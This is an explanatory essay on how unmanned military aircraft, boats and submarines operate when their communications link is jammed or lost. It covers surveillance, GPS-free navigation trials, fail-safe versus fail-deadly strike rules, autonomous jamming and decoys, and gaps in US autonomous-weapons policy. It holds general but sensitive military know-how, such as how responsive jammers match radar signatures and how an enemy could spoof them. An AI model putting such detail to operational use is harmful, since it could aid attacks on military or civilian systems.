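# Unmanned military systems without communications: surveillance, jamming, pre-programmed strikes and targets of opportunity

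## What is lost when the link is cut

Unmanned military systems are aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles that carry no crew. People operate them from a ground station, a ship or another aircraft through a link, which is the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands to the machine and sensor data back. An enemy can break the link by jamming, which means transmitting noise so strong that the receiver can't pick out the signal. Hills, distance and the curve of the Earth can also break it. A communications-denied environment is a place where the link is gone, or is too weak or too risky to use.

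Most unmanned systems in service depend on their operators for nearly everything. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats the communications link as the one critical weakness shared by drones, ground robots and uncrewed surface vessels. Operators use the link to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire, and most machines that lose it crash or drift off course. In Ukraine, a single small attack drone can occupy three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

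Some missions depend on the link less than others. In American defence writing between 2000 and 2016, a rough division emerged in which an aircraft out of contact could watch, jam enemy sensors and strike fixed targets that people had chosen before take-off, but a person would still choose any new target. Whether that division holds depends on what the link was being used for.

### What the link carries

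Flight commands are the most obvious part of the traffic. US Air Force colonel Mike Pietrucha (2015), in *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That*, notes that the pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft such as the Predator needs a two-way connection and may have to work with a delay of up to three seconds. If the commands stop, what the aircraft does next depends on its onboard software. According to StrategyPage's *Weapons*, a page on a military news site, most drones will then return to where they took off, whereas the CSIS account describes machines falling out of the sky. StrategyPage gives no figures, and an aircraft can fly home only if it can still work out where it is.

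A reconnaissance aircraft without a link cannot send back its pictures, so nobody sees them until it returns. C4ISRNET (2019), a defence technology outlet, called a scout that can navigate denied airspace but cannot transmit what it observes "at best, a liability". That seems too strong for an aircraft that comes back. In the 1960s and 1970s, the US Air Force flew thousands of reconnaissance missions over Vietnam, China and North Korea with unmanned aircraft called Fireflies. Pietrucha recounts that they followed a preprogrammed plan as best they could, and that helicopters caught them in mid-air at the end.

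The link also carries new orders. Controllers of the Block IV Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, can use its link to send it to a different target in flight. Many other guided weapons lack such a link. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) points out that a cruise missile may fly for several hours, so the people who launch it may have no detailed view of the target at the moment of impact. They have to decide beforehand whether to strike, based on the nature of the target and a general estimate of who is likely to be near it.

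The system also loses permission to attack if an operator has to approve each strike. No strike takes place without that approval, so the mission fails, but no weapon goes astray.

The order to abort matters most when something has already gone wrong. The standard example comes from NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E aircraft went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. One launched an AGM-130 at coordinates supplied by the air operations centre. An officer in the aircraft steers this weapon using the picture from an infrared sensor in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and the crew made out a tower, then a church. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field several hundred metres away. Aircrew who reviewed the tape afterwards could not positively identify a radar on it.

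In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study of accidents with such weapons for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Scharre (2016) uses the episode to separate three jobs that the crew was doing at once. They were essential operators, because the weapon could not have hit anything without them. They were moral agents, who judged that destroying the radar did not justify damaging a church. They were also a fail-safe, able to stop an attack when the facts turned out to be different from the plan. A GPS-guided bomb takes over the first job. People can still do the other two after release only if the bomb has a link and somebody can see the target area in time. Without the link, the bomb is just as accurate, but nobody can call off the attack once it has been released.

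### Jammed, faint or silent

Loss of the link is a different problem from satellite-navigation denial, the jamming or faking of GPS and similar signals. A drone that loses its link but still has good GPS can follow its route precisely, but no one can tell it to turn round. If it loses GPS but keeps the link, the operator may still be able to steer by the camera picture.

There are also ways to navigate without satellites. Many cruise missiles measure the ground beneath them with a radar altimeter and compare it with a stored map, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles take sightings on the stars. In *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*, his 2015 reply to Pietrucha in War on the Rocks, Scharre observes that short-range radio links can pass position and timing data to an aircraft that has lost GPS. An aircraft that also loses those links has one fewer substitute for satellites.

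Total loss of contact is the extreme case, since communications in contested airspace are "not an all-or-nothing proposition", as Scharre puts it. He expects an enemy to jam the satellite channels that now carry high-definition video. Radio links like those that F-22 and F-35 fighters use to communicate with aircraft of their own type are harder to jam and detect, but they have limited range and carry less data. Such a link might carry a still picture and a yes-or-no answer, which Scharre estimates takes very little capacity.

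Communications can also be intermittent. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, lists this among the operational problems that autonomy can ease. An aircraft with capable enough software can keep flying and searching while the link is down, then report when contact returns. A request for permission to attack can also wait until then if the target will still be there.

Communication is difficult under water even when nobody is interfering with it. Operators may also prefer that a stealthy aircraft transmit nothing, because a detectable signal gives away its position. The aircraft can still receive signals, so an order to abort may reach it even though it sends back no pictures. Scharre discusses cutting the link on purpose to keep hackers out, and thinks it a strange choice. Malicious software can still get in during maintenance, and the owners would then have no link through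 which to retake control.

### Who chooses the target

Arguments about autonomous weapons mostly concern two functions, selecting a particular target and engaging it, which means applying force to it. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which a June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered the department to revise, uses the same two terms. Three other terms describe a person's role in these functions.

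- **Human in the loop:** the system attacks a target only after a person has chosen or approved it.
- **Human on the loop:** the system can select and engage by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system selects and engages, and nobody is in a position to intervene.

A person on the loop needs a connection that works at the moment of attack. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons supervised this way, mainly systems that shoot down missiles and rockets arriving too fast for anyone to approve each shot. These weapons protect crewed ships, bases and vehicles. Their operators are close by, communicate with them by wire and can physically switch them off. On a distant unmanned aircraft, the same supervision depends on a radio signal. If that signal is lost, the aircraft either stops attacking or continues with the human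 out of the loop.

Keeping a human in the loop may not require a connection. Scharre, who also calls this semi-autonomous operation, describes it as a machine performing a task and then stopping to wait for approval. A cruise missile in flight does not wait for approval, yet he and Horowitz put it in the same category because a person chose the specific target before launch. In this usage, "in the loop" means that a person chose the target, whether or not anyone is watching when the weapon arrives. The division of missions relies on this reading. If the person had to be able to stop the attack up to the end, a strike without a link would always have the human out of the loop.

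### Flying alone and choosing alone

An aircraft that can fly itself cannot necessarily fight by itself. According to Scharre in War on the Rocks, highly automated aircraft like the X-47, an experimental American unmanned jet, could by 2015 navigate on their own and carry out simple missions such as reconnaissance or a strike on a fixed target. If one lost its link on the way to bomb a runway, its software could still keep it level, follow the route and release the weapon without human involvement, but people would have chosen the runway beforehand. If a previously unknown missile launcher appeared beside the route, the aircraft's ability to fly itself would not help it establish whose launcher it was or who was standing next to it.

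Scharre and Horowitz conclude that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless unless the task is specified. They also separate autonomy from complexity. A land mine is stationary and triggered by a simple switch, yet no person decides whom it will kill. The X-47 is far more sophisticated, but when it is used as described above, its planners make that decision.

### Where the division of missions came from

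The missions themselves come from an older planning exercise. In fiscal year 1999 the US Office of Naval Research began to plan a family of unmanned combat aircraft for 2020, and the National Research Council's *Review of ONR's Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles Program* (2000) assessed the work. The planning team, made up mainly of contractors, imagined a major war in which American forces lacked forward bases, faced an enemy with advanced technology and had no satellite communications whatever. It studied 12 missions under those conditions:

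- battle management and intelligence
- electronic combat
- suppression of enemy air defences
- strike
- assessment of bomb damage
- close air support, meaning attacks in support of troops on the ground
- mine countermeasures
- search and rescue
- resupply
- escort
- reconnaissance
- combat air patrol

The team sorted these by altitude. Aircraft at about 70,000 feet would relay communications and provide a local substitute for GPS, those at about 25,000 feet would do most of the surveillance, and those below 1,000 feet would deliver weapons, carry supplies and look for survivors. This was a sensible way to decide what aircraft to build, but it does not show which missions need a person, because it put bombing and resupply in the same tier. The scenario also did not involve a complete loss of contact, since the relay aircraft were meant to keep the others connected.

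The Office wanted human guidance to come only from the highest level of command, with software handling everything from take-off to the decision that a mission was complete. The National Research Council committee liked the direction, but many of its members thought the plan too ambitious about autonomy. The committee judged that the scenarios required capabilities orders of magnitude beyond anything available or in prospect. It recommended starting with direct remote control, then moving to high-level commands that the aircraft would carry out alone, and allowing total autonomy only once commanders had gained confidence. It predicted that Marines on the ground would at first insist on direct human control of any unmanned aircraft flying close air support. It also asked why the plan had left out smarter cruise missiles. The committee thus considered cases at both ends of the later division,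 but did not make that division in its assessment of the plan.

Scharre and Brimley (2014) drew an early version of that line in *20YY*, an article introducing a CNAS programme on robotic warfare. They foresaw autonomous systems that would jam, deceive and disable enemy sensors, and networks of unmanned aircraft that would search for mobile missile launchers on their own. When a network found one, it would relay the coordinates to human controllers "for strike approval".

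Pietrucha and Scharre debated the question the following year. Pietrucha, who had flown 156 combat missions as an electronic warfare officer, argued that a replacement for the fighter would have to master basic flying, adapting the plan under fire, and using the right weapon on the right target for the right reasons. To illustrate adapting the plan, he described a 1968 raid on the North Vietnamese airfield at Phuc Yen. The leading aircraft lost part of a wing and one engine and slowed to a speed at which its cluster bombs no longer worked properly, but the crew disabled two bombers by jettisoning their weapons and fuel tanks on top of them. He did not believe that any conceivable programming would produce that response. He also rejected remote control, because the enemy can attack the link. He concluded that a replacement would need full autonomy, which he considered a "showstopper" for the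 foreseeable future.

He made one concession. Engineers could already build what he called a reusable cruise missile, good only for dropping weapons on fixed targets.

Scharre replied in War on the Rocks that an unmanned aircraft needs enough autonomy to do a useful task under realistic conditions, not full autonomy. Even human aircrew don't have full autonomy, he wrote, since they work within training, rules of engagement and their commander's intent. He argued that unmanned aircraft already had enough autonomy for reconnaissance and strikes on fixed targets, and that people would still decide on targets over whatever protected links remained.

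The two men disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Both think that machines fall far short of human judgement in choosing targets, and both accept that an unmanned aircraft can hit a fixed target. Pietrucha lists the missions it cannot do: air-to-air combat, armed reconnaissance and close air support, in which the crew must find, identify and attack moving targets that emerge during the flight. They disagree about whether the simpler missions are worth having and how much of the link will survive. Pietrucha's doubts about the technology have held up better than one might expect. CSIS wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet fielded a drone able to do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, with Russia's V2U the closest. But the same analysis later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", so the matter is not quite settled.

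Scharre (2016) describes the division most fully, setting out three possible rules for an unmanned vehicle that has lost contact.

| Rule after loss of the link | Targets that people approved beforehand | Self-defence | New targets of opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | may attack | jamming and other non-lethal means only | no attack |
| Fail-dangerous | may attack | limited, proportional lethal force | no attack |
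| Fail-deadly | may attack | lethal force | may attack |

A target of opportunity is one that appears during the mission and nobody had individually chosen before launch. Scharre saw possible value in limited self-defence, but he was unsure that militaries would need the freedom to attack new targets even in contested airspace, since a person in a nearby aircraft could often still give approval. Speaking to The Cipher Brief, he asked whether a drone that has been cut off comes home or keeps taking pictures, and whether it may strike preplanned fixed targets, as a Tomahawk does, or engage a threat that nobody has authorised it to attack.

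All three rows of the table allow an attack on a target that people approved beforehand. A page earlier, where Scharre discusses supervised defensive weapons, "fail-safe" means that the weapon stops engaging targets altogether. For an attack aircraft out of contact, the term has come to mean that the aircraft still bombs approved targets. Calling this fail-safe assumes that a person's choice of target remains a good one throughout the flight, and the division of missions depends on the same assumption.

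Pietrucha's own experience suggests that the aim points planners pick before take-off are sometimes wrong. Two weeks after the church incident, he led a flight of four aircraft that found another church in its sights and again ditched its weapons. A second group in the same strike package found a private car and a busload of nuns at its assigned location and took its bombs home. In both cases, aircrew caught the mistake by looking at the target. Scharre's answer was that an image of about 15 kilobytes would be enough to recognise a church, but this works only if the aircraft still has a link that can send the image.

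## Surveillance without a link

A reconnaissance aircraft that loses contact with its operators still has to keep to its route, work out where it is, record what it sees and get the record to somebody who can use it. Keeping to the route is the easiest part, since planners can program it before take-off. But *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Hoehn, Sayler and DeVine, 2022), a report for the US Congress, points out that most military models need GPS to follow it. The crew of a manned aircraft could fall back on a paper map, and much recent research amounts to giving unmanned aircraft a map that their software can use.

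### Finding position without satellites

The oldest substitute for satellite navigation is inertial navigation. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure how the aircraft speeds up and turns, and a computer adds up these measurements from a known starting point to get its speed and then its position. The system neither sends nor receives a signal, so an enemy has nothing to jam. But the computer also adds up the sensors' errors. On a short flight, a constant error *b* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. An error of one millimetre per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, makes the calculated position wrong by roughly 180 metres after ten minutes.

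Engineers call this drift, and it is large even with good equipment. *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026) uses flight data from a Cessna that flew near Ottawa with a navigation-grade inertial system. At the start of the stretches used for testing, the inertial position was already wrong by between 92 and 2,203 metres, and an error of two kilometres is enough to make an aircraft photograph the wrong village.

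An aircraft can correct its drift against a stored map. Cruise missiles do this with a radar altimeter, and newer systems use a camera. *SatFix* (2026) tested software that estimates a drone's position by comparing a single slanting photograph with satellite maps. Over 45,306 images, the median error was about 46 metres, with 17% of estimates within 10 metres and 66% within 100 metres. A drone in flight can check each estimate against the previous one and against its inertial sensors, so it doesn't have to rely on one image. The system in *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) instead matches the shapes of buildings to maps of their outlines. It needs buildings to match, but no compass heading or satellite photographs.

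Navigating without satellites is harder close to the ground. SPRIN-D, a German federal innovation agency, held a contest at an airbase in Bavaria in which drones had to fly a 9-kilometre course below 25 metres without satellite navigation. The organisers banned scouting flights and handed out the waypoints on a paper map half an hour before the start. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the winning team from the Czech Technical University, reports that only three of the nine European teams flew more than 100 metres. Some teams tried matching camera images to satellite photographs, but this proved highly unreliable at that height because a camera among the treetops captures walls and trunks, while satellite photographs show roofs.

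The winning drone scanned its surroundings with a laser and built a small height map of nearby trees and buildings. It then looked for the same pattern of tall edges in public survey data. Between matches, it estimated its own movement from a camera and inertial sensors. Its software kept many candidate positions at once and dropped those that didn't fit the measured heights. The average error on the contest flights was about 11 metres or less, compared with as much as 53 metres for the movement estimates alone. The map helped most among buildings and least over open fields, and on two of the six flights the correction made the result slightly worse. The team had to reconstruct the true flight paths by hand, so differences of a metre or two mean little. The longest listed flight was under 1.4 kilometres, mainly because batteries ran out.

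Magnetic navigation works without a view of the ground. Rocks cause small local variations in the Earth's magnetic field, and an aircraft can compare its readings with a map of these variations. Q-CTRL, a company that develops quantum sensors, reported its own flight trials at 3,600 feet in *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (2025). The best final error was 22 metres, about 15 times smaller than that of an inertial system that also received velocity measurements. The error did not grow with the length of the flight, but it fell below about 100 metres only occasionally.

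Errors of this size hardly affect route-following, but they matter more when the aircraft reports what it detects, because it calculates an object's position from its own. If its estimate of its own position is off by 50 metres, the position it reports for a missile launcher will be off by about 50 metres too.

### Sorting the pictures on board

When the link works, people watch the video live and can ask for a second look. Without it, the aircraft stores hours of images and moves on before anyone has seen them. Detection software, trained on labelled images to find and name objects, can pick out the few images worth sending, so a brief or weak connection is enough for a report. It also allows the aircraft to turn back for a closer look without human instruction.

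Lockheed Martin and the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested a surveillance pod on an F-16 fighter during a simulated loss of communications. Lockheed Martin's press release *Artificial Intelligence Powers Novel ISR Capability For Operations In Denied Communications Environments* (2020) describes how the pod's software found a target, worked out its location, planned a route to it and photographed it for confirmation. The release does not give the number of runs, the distances or the rate of false alarms. Because an F-16 has a pilot, the trial tested the sensor and its software but did not show that an unmanned aircraft could do the job alone.

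*Autonomous Aerial Search and Revisit Behavior for Communication Limited Environments* (Cui, Shastry and colleagues, University of Maryland and US Army Research Laboratory) describes small drones that divide an area between them and sweep it in parallel lines. The software estimates the position of each object it detects, then plans a short route back to all of them. If the radio drops out, each drone stores the positions and pictures and sends them when contact returns.

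In the field trial, two drones searched about 100 acres for five dummies in army uniform and one person. The sweep took just under six minutes and the return visits just under four. The drones found three of the six. Of the three they missed, two were in a meadow similar in colour to the uniforms and the other was lying down.

In separate flights, the team counted how often the software spotted a person in pictures that contained one. With the camera tilted 60 degrees below the horizon, the software did best at a height of 20 metres, where it succeeded 37% of the time. At 15 metres, the height of the field trial's sweep, it succeeded 28% of the time. A drone takes many pictures of the same spot, but a uniform that blends into the grass in one picture blends into it in the next. This is probably why the drones missed half the objects. If each picture were an independent chance, ten taken from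 15 metres would find the person 96% of the time.

The conditions were also easier than on a real mission without a link, because GPS and the radio both worked and operators redrew the routes for the return visits. But the team used a very small detection model that could run on the drone, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current software could achieve.

### What a delay costs

Storing pictures until contact returns makes sense only if they will still be useful then. A picture of an aircraft parked at an airfield shows its correct location until it takes off, which could happen at any time. An analyst can work out that location from the runway and hangars in the picture, even if the drone's estimate of its own position was somewhat wrong.

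A mobile missile launcher may drive away as soon as the drone has passed. At speed *v*, it can be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)² after time *t*. At 40 kilometres an hour, the circle covers about 140 square kilometres after ten minutes and 1,260 after half an hour. Roads and rough ground make the real search area smaller, but a report can still become useless before the drone gets home.

In his MIT master's thesis, *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*, Southern (2010) found a similar difference between searching for targets and tracking them. He simulated 3,780 ten-minute missions in which four unmanned vehicles and a ground station looked for ten moving targets, with a computer model standing in for the human operator. He varied the delay on each link from zero to ten seconds and also removed some of the links.

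Any delay cut the share of targets found by 2 to 4 percentage points, from about 57%, but longer delays did no further harm. Removing links made no measurable difference to the search. Tracking suffered much more. With a ten-second delay, the share of time that the vehicles kept track of targets they had found fell by about 4 points if every vehicle had a direct link to the ground station, and by about 15 points if messages had to travel round a ring from one vehicle to the next, which could take 40 seconds.

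This happens because a vehicle can search its own area whatever the others are doing, but a moving target is lost unless a vehicle returns to it in time, and the message assigning that job arrives late. Southern slowed and thinned the links but never cut them, so his figures don't show what happens with no communication. His simulated operator also behaved the same way however bad the network became, and he acknowledges that real people might not.

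*Shield AI's V-BAT UAS operational in Ukraine since August 2024*, Rozouvan's article for the defence publisher Janes, describes flights by the V-BAT, an American drone that takes off vertically. In August 2024 it reportedly located Russian Buk air-defence launchers about 100 kilometres behind the front line while the Russians were jamming satellite navigation and communications. Ukrainian forces then destroyed the launchers with HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket system. The account comes from the manufacturer and does not explain how the coordinates reached Ukrainian forces. Either the drone kept or quickly regained some contact, or the launchers stayed in place long enough for the coordinates to remain accurate.

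### In service and on trial

Drones routinely fly set routes and return automatically. Reconnaissance drones that can fly without GPS are also in service, although the evidence comes mostly from the companies that sell them. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Surpasses 130 V-BAT Sorties in Ukraine* reports the manufacturer's count of flights in Ukraine. In EMPR's *New Ukrainian Recon Drone*, the maker of the Buntar-3 says that special forces, ground forces, marines and the separate drone branch all use it. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, Fire Point's chief executive says the company's long-range strike drones use camera images and a map to make a final course correction.

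Other systems are at an earlier stage. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team that has been testing optical navigation in Ukraine, so that a mission can continue when all radio and satellite links are down. The published results for magnetic navigation, laser height-matching and the search-and-revisit drones come from trials that the developers measured themselves.

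None of these trials involved a boat or a submarine. Surface vessels can use many of the same methods as aircraft, though the open sea offers few landmarks. Neither GPS nor ordinary radio works under water, so a submerged vehicle's position error grows like that of an aircraft using inertial navigation alone. The vehicle has to come near the surface to fix its position or send a burst of data, and it risks detection each time. Planners who bring it up less often reduce that risk but receive older reports.

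### How much oversight surveillance needs

An unarmed aircraft can't shoot the wrong person, which is the main reason to think it can safely fly unsupervised. This argument holds for the flight but doesn't account for what people later do with the aircraft's report.

In the Maryland field trial, the software labelled a lamp pole as a person. Operators could open the picture and see the mistake at once, but they could not have checked if a weak link had carried only the label and coordinates. The position can be wrong even when the label is right. Cui and colleagues found that, with the camera at a shallow angle, a one-metre mistake in marking an object in the picture shifted its estimated position by about five metres, on top of any error in the drone's own position. Commanders may have time to send another drone to check a parked aircraft, but they have the strongest reason to skip the check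 when a launcher is about to move. A surveillance report can therefore need as much human attention as a strike, but people can review it after the flight, before anyone acts on it.

When a drone strays over a border, the consequences are harder to undo. In March 2026, Ukrainian drones on their way to attack Russian ports came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours. One hit the chimney of an Estonian power station, and the government held an emergency session. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that officials and analysts saw Russian jamming and faking of satellite signals as a likely cause, but that nobody knew whether Russia was steering the drones on purpose. Some of the targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, far enough for small navigation errors to grow.

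In May a drone hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian official again blamed faked signals. The incident escalated tensions in the governing coalition, and the prime minister announced her resignation on 14 May. Five days later, a NATO fighter shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia, and Russia's foreign intelligence service threatened Latvia (Kyiv Independent, *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*). Drones were still straying later in the year. *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat* (Hindustan Times) reports that Moscow accused Ukraine of using NATO airspace as cover.

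These were strike drones, and a reconnaissance drone without explosives would have done less damage. Anadolu's *Дроны на чужом небе* reports at least eight cases in the Baltic states since March. In it, the Estonian security analyst Marek Kohv calls the jamming explanation technically plausible but says such cases are relatively rare, given how many drones Ukraine sends. However, a reconnaissance drone has the same navigation problem as a strike drone, and a government that detects an unknown drone on radar can't tell whether it is armed.

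Even an unarmed aircraft can bring two countries close to fighting. Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone in 2019, and the Trump administration reportedly considered retaliatory strikes before deciding against them. Hoehn and colleagues also report a counterargument, that governments treat the loss of an unmanned aircraft as less serious than the loss of a crewed one. The American decision not to strike fits that view, but such restraint isn't automatic, since the administration reportedly considered striking.

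Planners can reduce the risk by programming a boundary that the aircraft must not cross. In the Maryland trial, operators changed the automatically planned routes partly to keep the drones inside such a boundary, which they could do because the radio worked. Without a link, operators have to check the routes before take-off. The boundary also protects a neighbouring country only if the aircraft estimates its own position correctly. A drone whose inertial system may be two kilometres off needs a margin of more than two kilometres, and faked satellite signals can lead it across the border while its software still calculates that it is well inside.

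## Jamming and decoys without a link

American planners have treated jamming as one of the safer jobs to leave to a machine, although a jammer's mistakes take effect immediately, while people can catch a reconnaissance aircraft's mistakes after it lands. Scharre's strictest rule for an aircraft out of contact, which he called fail-safe, still allows it to jam in self-defence.

Jamming works against radars as well as radio links. A decoy imitates an aircraft on radar, so that the defenders track it, switch on more radars or fire at it. Some flying decoys also carry a jammer.

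### How they work alone

In preset jamming, the simplest form, planners choose the route, frequencies and times before take-off. The aircraft starts transmitting at the planned time or position. This works against a radar whose location and signal the planners already know, but fails if the enemy has since moved the radar or changed its settings.

A responsive jammer can identify a radar and respond to it without a link. Its receiver first measures each incoming signal's frequency, pulse length, pulse interval and direction. Software compares these measurements with a library of known emitters, which intelligence staff have compiled from earlier recordings. If the signal matches a radar in the library, the jammer transmits the response that planners paired with that radar. It then pauses transmission to check whether the radar has switched frequency or shut down.

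A jammer's library of recorded signals is no help against a signal that nobody has recorded, and modern radars can change their pulses in software from moment to moment. In 2012 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Adaptive Radar Countermeasures to address this problem. Its software was meant to analyse an unfamiliar radar during the flight, try a response, observe how the radar's behaviour changed and adjust. The software has to infer from that behaviour whether the jamming worked, because it has no access to the enemy operator's screen.

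Planners can review everything a preset jammer will transmit and every entry in a responsive jammer's library. With adaptive software, they can review only its method and limits, because it has yet to devise its responses.

A decoy can be simpler still, as it may need only a planned route. Because a small drone returns a weak radar echo, the decoy carries a reflector or an amplifier to strengthen the echo. It flies at a speed and height typical of the aircraft it imitates.

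Militaries want unmanned aircraft for jamming because a jammer works better close to the radar, where commanders are least willing to send a crew. The jammer's signal weakens with the square of the distance, so halving the distance quadruples the power that reaches the radar. A small jammer nearby can therefore match a much larger one far away. The aircraft's communications link is also most likely to fail that close to enemy defences.

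### Systems in service

The American ADM-160 Miniature Air-Launched Decoy flies a programmed route after an aircraft releases it, and a later version adds a jammer. Photographs of wreckage in eastern Ukraine showed in 2023 that Ukrainian forces were using the decoy. Hoehn and colleagues include it in their 2022 report, but they list electronic warfare as a possible future mission for unmanned aircraft rather than a current one, which fits reusable aircraft better than expendable decoys.

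Reusable jammers have since begun to appear. In May 2025 the Royal Air Force announced StormShroud, a small drone that carries a jammer to disrupt enemy radars and protect crewed fighters. Russia has taken a cheaper approach with the Gerbera, a drone made largely of foam and plywood. Through 2025 Russia sent large numbers of Gerberas alongside armed drones so that Ukrainian defenders would waste ammunition. Militaries keep these systems' emitter libraries and response rules secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how autonomous the systems are.

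### Why militaries leave the job to software

Jamming is automated partly because a radar can change frequency many times a second, too fast for an operator to approve each response. The jammer's own transmissions may also interfere with its link, so constant supervision would be awkward even without enemy jamming.

Recognising a radar is also easier in some respects than recognising a vehicle in a photograph. A radar has to transmit to be useful, and its pulses follow patterns that software can measure. However, a match usually identifies the type of radar and gives little indication of who owns it. Russia and Ukraine both operate the Soviet-designed S-300 and Buk air-defence systems, so a jammer that relied on the library alone could jam its own side's radar.

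The main argument is that such a mistake does less harm than a mistaken missile strike. Jamming acts on equipment and normally leaves it undamaged, so the radar works again when the transmission stops. An operator whom a missile would have killed loses a few minutes of coverage instead.

### The exemption in American policy

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current published text of Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three to approve them again before fielding. One exception covers "Autonomous weapon systems used to apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets", if the use accords with a separate directive on non-lethal weapons. Non-kinetic force works by something other than impact or blast, and materiel targets are equipment,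 not people.

The wording may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to issue an update. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still treated the update as pending in late July. No replacement was publicly known in early October, though the department could have issued one without announcing it.

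The exemption removes only the senior review. An exempt weapon must still undergo realistic testing against opponents who adapt, and must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions, and without a link it can only stop. The department's acquisition rules must also require officials to record why a weapon qualifies for the exemption, before development and again before fielding. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, compares this to adding a box to tick, so that someone always asks whether a weapon needs review.

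It is not entirely clear whether the exemption covers ordinary jamming. The Department of Defense gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example in the 2012 version of the clause. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, therefore read that version as allowing the development and full use of autonomous weapons for electronic attack on equipment. The 2023 version omits the example. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, does not comment on the omission, but he annotated only the changes he found most significant.

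The cross-reference is also a problem because an exempt use has to accord with the Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013), a directive that expressly excludes jamming and electromagnetic deception from its scope. On a strict reading, a jammer therefore cannot qualify for the exemption. The 2012 example makes it more likely that the drafters meant to exempt at least some electronic attack and worded the cross-reference badly, but the 2023 text no longer includes that example.

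A drone that carries only a jammer might fall outside Directive 3000.09, because the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. Scharre's example of an unarmed platform is a surveillance drone. A jammer is harder to classify, since the directive expressly covers non-kinetic force by weapon systems. If officials class the drone as an autonomous weapon and apply the exemption, it skips the senior review but must still meet the directive's testing and documentation rules. None of these requirements apply if they class it as unarmed.

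### When the effect spreads

The directive on non-lethal weapons defines reversible effects as the ability to return the target to its earlier working state, measured by the time and effort that recovery takes. A jammed radar easily meets this definition, but the definition covers only the target, and other people may depend on the same signal or on what the radar shows. The directive also states that non-lethal weapons do not eliminate the risk of death or permanent injury.

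In January 2007 a US Navy exercise accidentally jammed GPS around San Diego harbour for about two hours, and pagers used to summon emergency doctors reportedly stopped working. Every receiver recovered when the transmission ended, but a patient who needed one of those doctors during the outage could have died or suffered lasting harm.

In a more serious case, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost satellite navigation on 25 December 2024 as it approached Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. The crew abandoned two attempts to land before a Russian air-defence missile exploded near the aircraft. It crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. The case shows how jamming can add to other dangers by making it harder for a crew to land or leave while air defences are firing. It does not show that jamming alone is deadly, because the missile brought the aircraft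 down.

Limiting where a jammer may fly gives only partial protection, because its signal can reach an airport well outside the permitted area. From a height of *h* metres, the horizon is about 3.57√*h* kilometres away, so an aircraft at 3,000 metres has a line of sight of roughly 195 kilometres over flat ground. A directional antenna narrows the affected area, and the signal weakens with distance, but planners still have to calculate where it will be strong enough to interfere. They can do this fairly well for preset jamming. It is harder with adaptive software, which may choose a frequency or power level they did not consider. They can forbid the frequencies that civil aviation and emergency services use, although some military systems share those frequencies or work close to them.

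Jammers can disrupt their own side's communications even when people control them. In Iraq, American jammers that blocked the radio triggers of roadside bombs also interfered with American troops' radios. Soldiers who notice the interference can ask for a jammer to be turned off, if they can still reach whoever controls it. An unmanned jammer without a link cannot receive that request, so planners need to protect friendly frequencies in advance and set a time for the transmission to end. A short limit reduces the harm from a mistake, but the jamming may stop while a friendly aircraft still needs it.

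An enemy could also deliberately trigger a responsive jammer. If the jammer transmits whenever it recognises a certain radar, broadcasting a copy of that radar's signal near an airport might set it off there. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, raised a similar concern in a letter to the defense secretary. He wrote that foreign actors could deliberately cause incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems, and that the United States could lose access to bases or airspace if an incident harmed civilians or allies. His letter concerned autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in general, but a jammer that disrupted a host country's airports could plausibly lead to the same loss of access.

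### When defenders fire at a decoy

A decoy can work without carrying explosives, but the defensive fire it is meant to provoke can be dangerous. If defenders fire at a decoy over a city, falling interceptor missiles or their debris may kill people on the ground.

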